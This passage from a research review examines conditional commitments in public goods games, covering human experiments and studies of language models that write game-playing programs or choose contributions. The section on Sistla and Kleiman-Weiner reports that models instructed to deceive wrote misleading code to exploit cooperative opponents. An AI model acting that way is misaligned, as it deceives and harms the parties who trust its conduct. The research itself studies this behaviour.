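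Groups may have done well anyway because a θ of 0.6 makes defection easy to deter. Suppose two members contribute with a quorum of 5 and the other three contribute unconditionally, so that everyone gets 30 points. If one of the two strict members withdraws, the other stops as well, and the defector gets 10 + 3 × 6 = 28. If an unconditional contributor withdraws, both strict members stop, and the defector gets 10 + 2 × 6 = 22. Two strict members out of five are therefore enough to make full contribution an equilibrium. In the running example with θ = 0.4, it takes three, so the same mixture of careful and careless choices might not have worked.

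In the published version of this work, Reischmann and Oechssler also report that all stable outcomes matched the model and that quorums significantly raised contributions. Oechssler and colleagues then tested the two-offer version, in which contributions can vary in size. With complete information, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient. This would rarely happen by chance, because few combinations of variable contributions are efficient. Contributions were again higher than without conditions. With incomplete information, they were fairly high and did not decline over time.

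In all these experiments, players sent numbers to a central procedure that also carried out the result. Nobody could announce a quorum of 3 and then keep their points, as a free-form program could. The experiments show that people can use quorums well when a central procedure reads and enforces them.

### Unanimous agreements to give all or half

Gürdal and colleagues tested a stricter condition with 96 undergraduates at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Participants played ten periods in fixed groups of four, with 20 points each per period and θ = 0.4. In each period, every member decided whether to consent to an agreement and how much to contribute if it failed. The agreement took effect only if all four consented. It required each member to contribute all 20 points in half of the groups and 10 points in the rest.

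| | Agreement to give all | Agreement to give half |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each member if all consent | 32 | 26 |
| Groups that agreed in more than half of the periods | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Average payoff when a group did not agree | 21.8 | 23.7 |

About 80% of people consented at first under both versions. At that rate, if people decide independently, the chance that everyone consents is 41% in a group of four and about 1% in a group of 20. From the third period onwards, consent was higher under the full agreement, and average contributions stayed at 75% of the maximum or more. Under the half agreement, average contributions never reached 50%.

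Gürdal and colleagues explain the gap by extending their result that no group can make all its members better off by leaving a full agreement. If the agreement requires only a share *k* of each person's points, the result still holds when

θ ≥ 1/(*nk*)

With four members, θ must be at least 0.25 for the full agreement and at least 0.5 for the half agreement. The experiment's value of 0.4 meets the first requirement but not the second. (The paper's first proposition prints the condition for the full agreement as θ below 1/*n*. This is a misprint, since the proof relies on θ being above 1/*n*.)

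Under the half agreement, all four members could refuse to consent, contribute 20 points each anyway and get 32 instead of 26. No smaller group could gain this way, because even three members who gave everything would get only 24 each. But nothing would bind the four to their plan, and any one of them could get 44 by keeping their points while the others contributed.

Some participants seem to have tried this plan. In the first seven periods of the half version, a few people refused to consent but offered more than the required 10 points. Gürdal and colleagues think these people were probably signalling that the group could do better. These offers declined over time, as voluntary contributions usually do.

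The results fit this explanation, but the two versions also differ in how much people gain by agreeing. Compared with everyone keeping their points, the full agreement gains each member 12 points and the half agreement only 6. People may therefore be more tempted to refuse the half agreement if they expect others to contribute without one. If three members consent and the fourth refuses and gives nothing, the fourth does better than under the agreement when the other three still contribute more than 15 points in total in the half version, or more than 30 in the full version.

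The average payoffs in the table imply that when groups failed to agree, three members together gave an average of about 18 points in the half version and 9 in the full version. By that measure, a member could gain by refusing in the half version but not in the full one. The comparison is rough because the averages include the generous people who refused, and a refusal matters only when the other three have all consented. The experiment cannot separate the effect of group deviations from the effect of smaller gains. It also had no groups that played without the option of an agreement, so it does not measure how much either version raised contributions.

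Many participants learned the safest way to take part, which is to consent but offer nothing if the agreement fails. A unanimity program behaves the same way. Between 15% and just over 20% of participants did this at first, and over half did by the last period. Gürdal and colleagues call this the dominant strategy, although a participant can earn more by refusing if the others contribute enough without an agreement.

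### A common commitment or separate ones

Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three ways to negotiate contributions in groups of four unequal players, as in their model. Members first decided whether to take part. Those who did could then make and revise proposals before committing themselves, and finally everyone chose how much to invest. The proposals worked differently in each version:

- **Individual commitments:** each participant's final proposal bound only that participant.
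- **Complex common commitments:** participants proposed a separate amount for each person, and a proposal became binding only if all of them agreed to it.
- **Uniform common commitments:** each participant proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal bound all participants.

The uniform version resembles minimum matching, except that people could stay out or invest more than the minimum. The table shows the results when the computer enforced commitments. It gives commitments and investments as percentages of the amounts that maximise the group's payoff, averaged over everyone, including those who stayed out.

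| Negotiation | Took part | Committed | Invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 83% | 40% | 45% |
| Complex common | 88% | 33% | 48% |
| Uniform common | 82% | 73% | 83% |

Only 43% of negotiations over complex agreements succeeded, but participants who reached one committed to 87% of the best amount on average. The uniform version always produced a commitment, and participants committed to 89% of the best amount on average, or 96% when all four took part.

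These 212 people each played five times, with a new anonymous group each time. They had little chance to build a reputation or train their partners, so the advantage of uniform commitments does not depend on a long relationship. This design is closer to a one-shot program game than Reischmann's, although participants could see one another's proposals and revise their own before committing.

Schmidt and Ockenfels also ran versions in which commitments were not binding. Self-interested players would then invest nothing under any of the three procedures, but uniform commitments still produced the most cooperation. Uniform commitments also benefited the most from enforcement. Earlier experiments with minimum contributions mostly had similar results, though a few suggest that a minimum can discourage people who would otherwise have given more.

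The high participation rate may not carry over to larger groups. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's model, uniform commitments reach the efficient outcome if at least three of the four members take part, so only one can free-ride. The 82% rate means that 3.3 members per group took part on average, which is fairly close to that minimum. In a larger group, many more people could stay out before the others lost their reason to contribute, and the experiment cannot show whether they would.

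### Language models that write programs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read and write code, so they can play program games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models read strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

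The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still scored 84%. Models made more mistakes on programs that act partly at random. Newer models would probably score higher.

This task is easier than checking a quorum because an opponent that always cooperates has no conditions of its own, so the model never has to work out what two programs will do when each depends on the other. Errors also add up in groups. If a reader judged each program correctly 88% of the time and its errors were independent, it would judge all four other programs in a group of five correctly about 60% of the time. All five members would judge all the others correctly about 8% of the time. Under unanimity, one wrong reading could stop everyone from contributing.

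Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 models write programs to play each other in two games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in the other, players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking the wrong colour. Each program received the other's code when it ran. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. After each match, the models saw the result and the opposing program and could rewrite their own.

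The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The study is unusual in allowing hostile code. Models told to use deception tried to exploit their opponents most often, and some wrote code designed to mislead. They took some payoff from the cooperative models but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

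Programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied increasingly on the opponent's past moves, often through variants of tit for tat. This works in a ten-round match, but a one-shot public goods game has no past moves to use. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models would write programs that cooperate by reading code alone.

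The researchers also calculated which instructions would spread if those with higher payoffs became more common. In the coin game, models that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones could each be stable, so the outcome would depend on the starting population.

All these games had two players, as did the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues described earlier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call this a limitation and suggest testing larger groups next, partly because two models might team up against a third. Neither study tests whether models can count contributors, agree on a quorum or settle who free-rides. The learning agents in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* submitted conditional offers, but a shared mechanism worked out the result, so the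 agents did not have to read one another's code.

### Language models that choose contributions directly

Other experiments put language models in public goods games without programs. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed much less than ordinary language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members.

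| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share who gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary models | 13.7 to 18.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

The pattern is not uniform. o3-mini had no free-riders at its medium reasoning setting, and its average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning, even though free-riding was most common at the highest setting. The results are also hard to apply to the ordinary game because the models could choose to join a group with sanctions. Ordinary models mostly joined it, while o1-mini did so only 28% of the time, so the models often faced different incentives when deciding how much to give.

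Free-riding can also be a correct response to the rules, because it is the dominant strategy when there are no conditions or sanctions. A player who reasons the same way would contribute when pivotal, so a model that free-rides in the ordinary game might cooperate reliably in a program game. A model that contributes out of habit might be exploited. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test conditional commitments, so their results don't show whether either of these happens.

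Ordinary models do not always keep contributing either. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model play ten rounds, each choosing whether to contribute in every round. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, with θ at about 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97. Contribution rates generally started between 40% and 60% and then declined, much as they do among people. Rates were higher when θ was higher, although not contributing was the dominant strategy at all three values.

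The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Contributions fell faster when the researchers presented the game in Vietnamese than in English. When they told the models to be selfish, contribution rates were about 2% or less. An AI model's behaviour in these games therefore depends on the aims and wording it receives, as well as the payoffs.

Groups of models can do worse when their members see more of what others do. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played for 20 rounds. By default, each copy saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. The researchers then let some copies see the past choices of particular others. In a public goods game with θ = 0.5, the group did best when no copy could see another's individual choices, because copies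 that could see them tended to imitate low contributions.

The researchers found a less regular pattern when the group had to reach a total before anyone benefited from the good. There were 90 possible links through which one copy could observe another:

| Links | Group's total payoff, with later rounds counting less |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,628 |
| 40 | 3,057 |
| 70 | 3,572 |
| 90 | 2,793 |

Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spread free-riding but also helped the group coordinate to reach the target, and that the balance between the two shifted as they added links. Results varied widely between runs at intermediate numbers of links, so the recovery at 70 is uncertain. The experiment used only one model, and a stronger one might respond differently.

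Access to past choices is also different from access to programs, which can make one player's contribution depend on another's in the same round.
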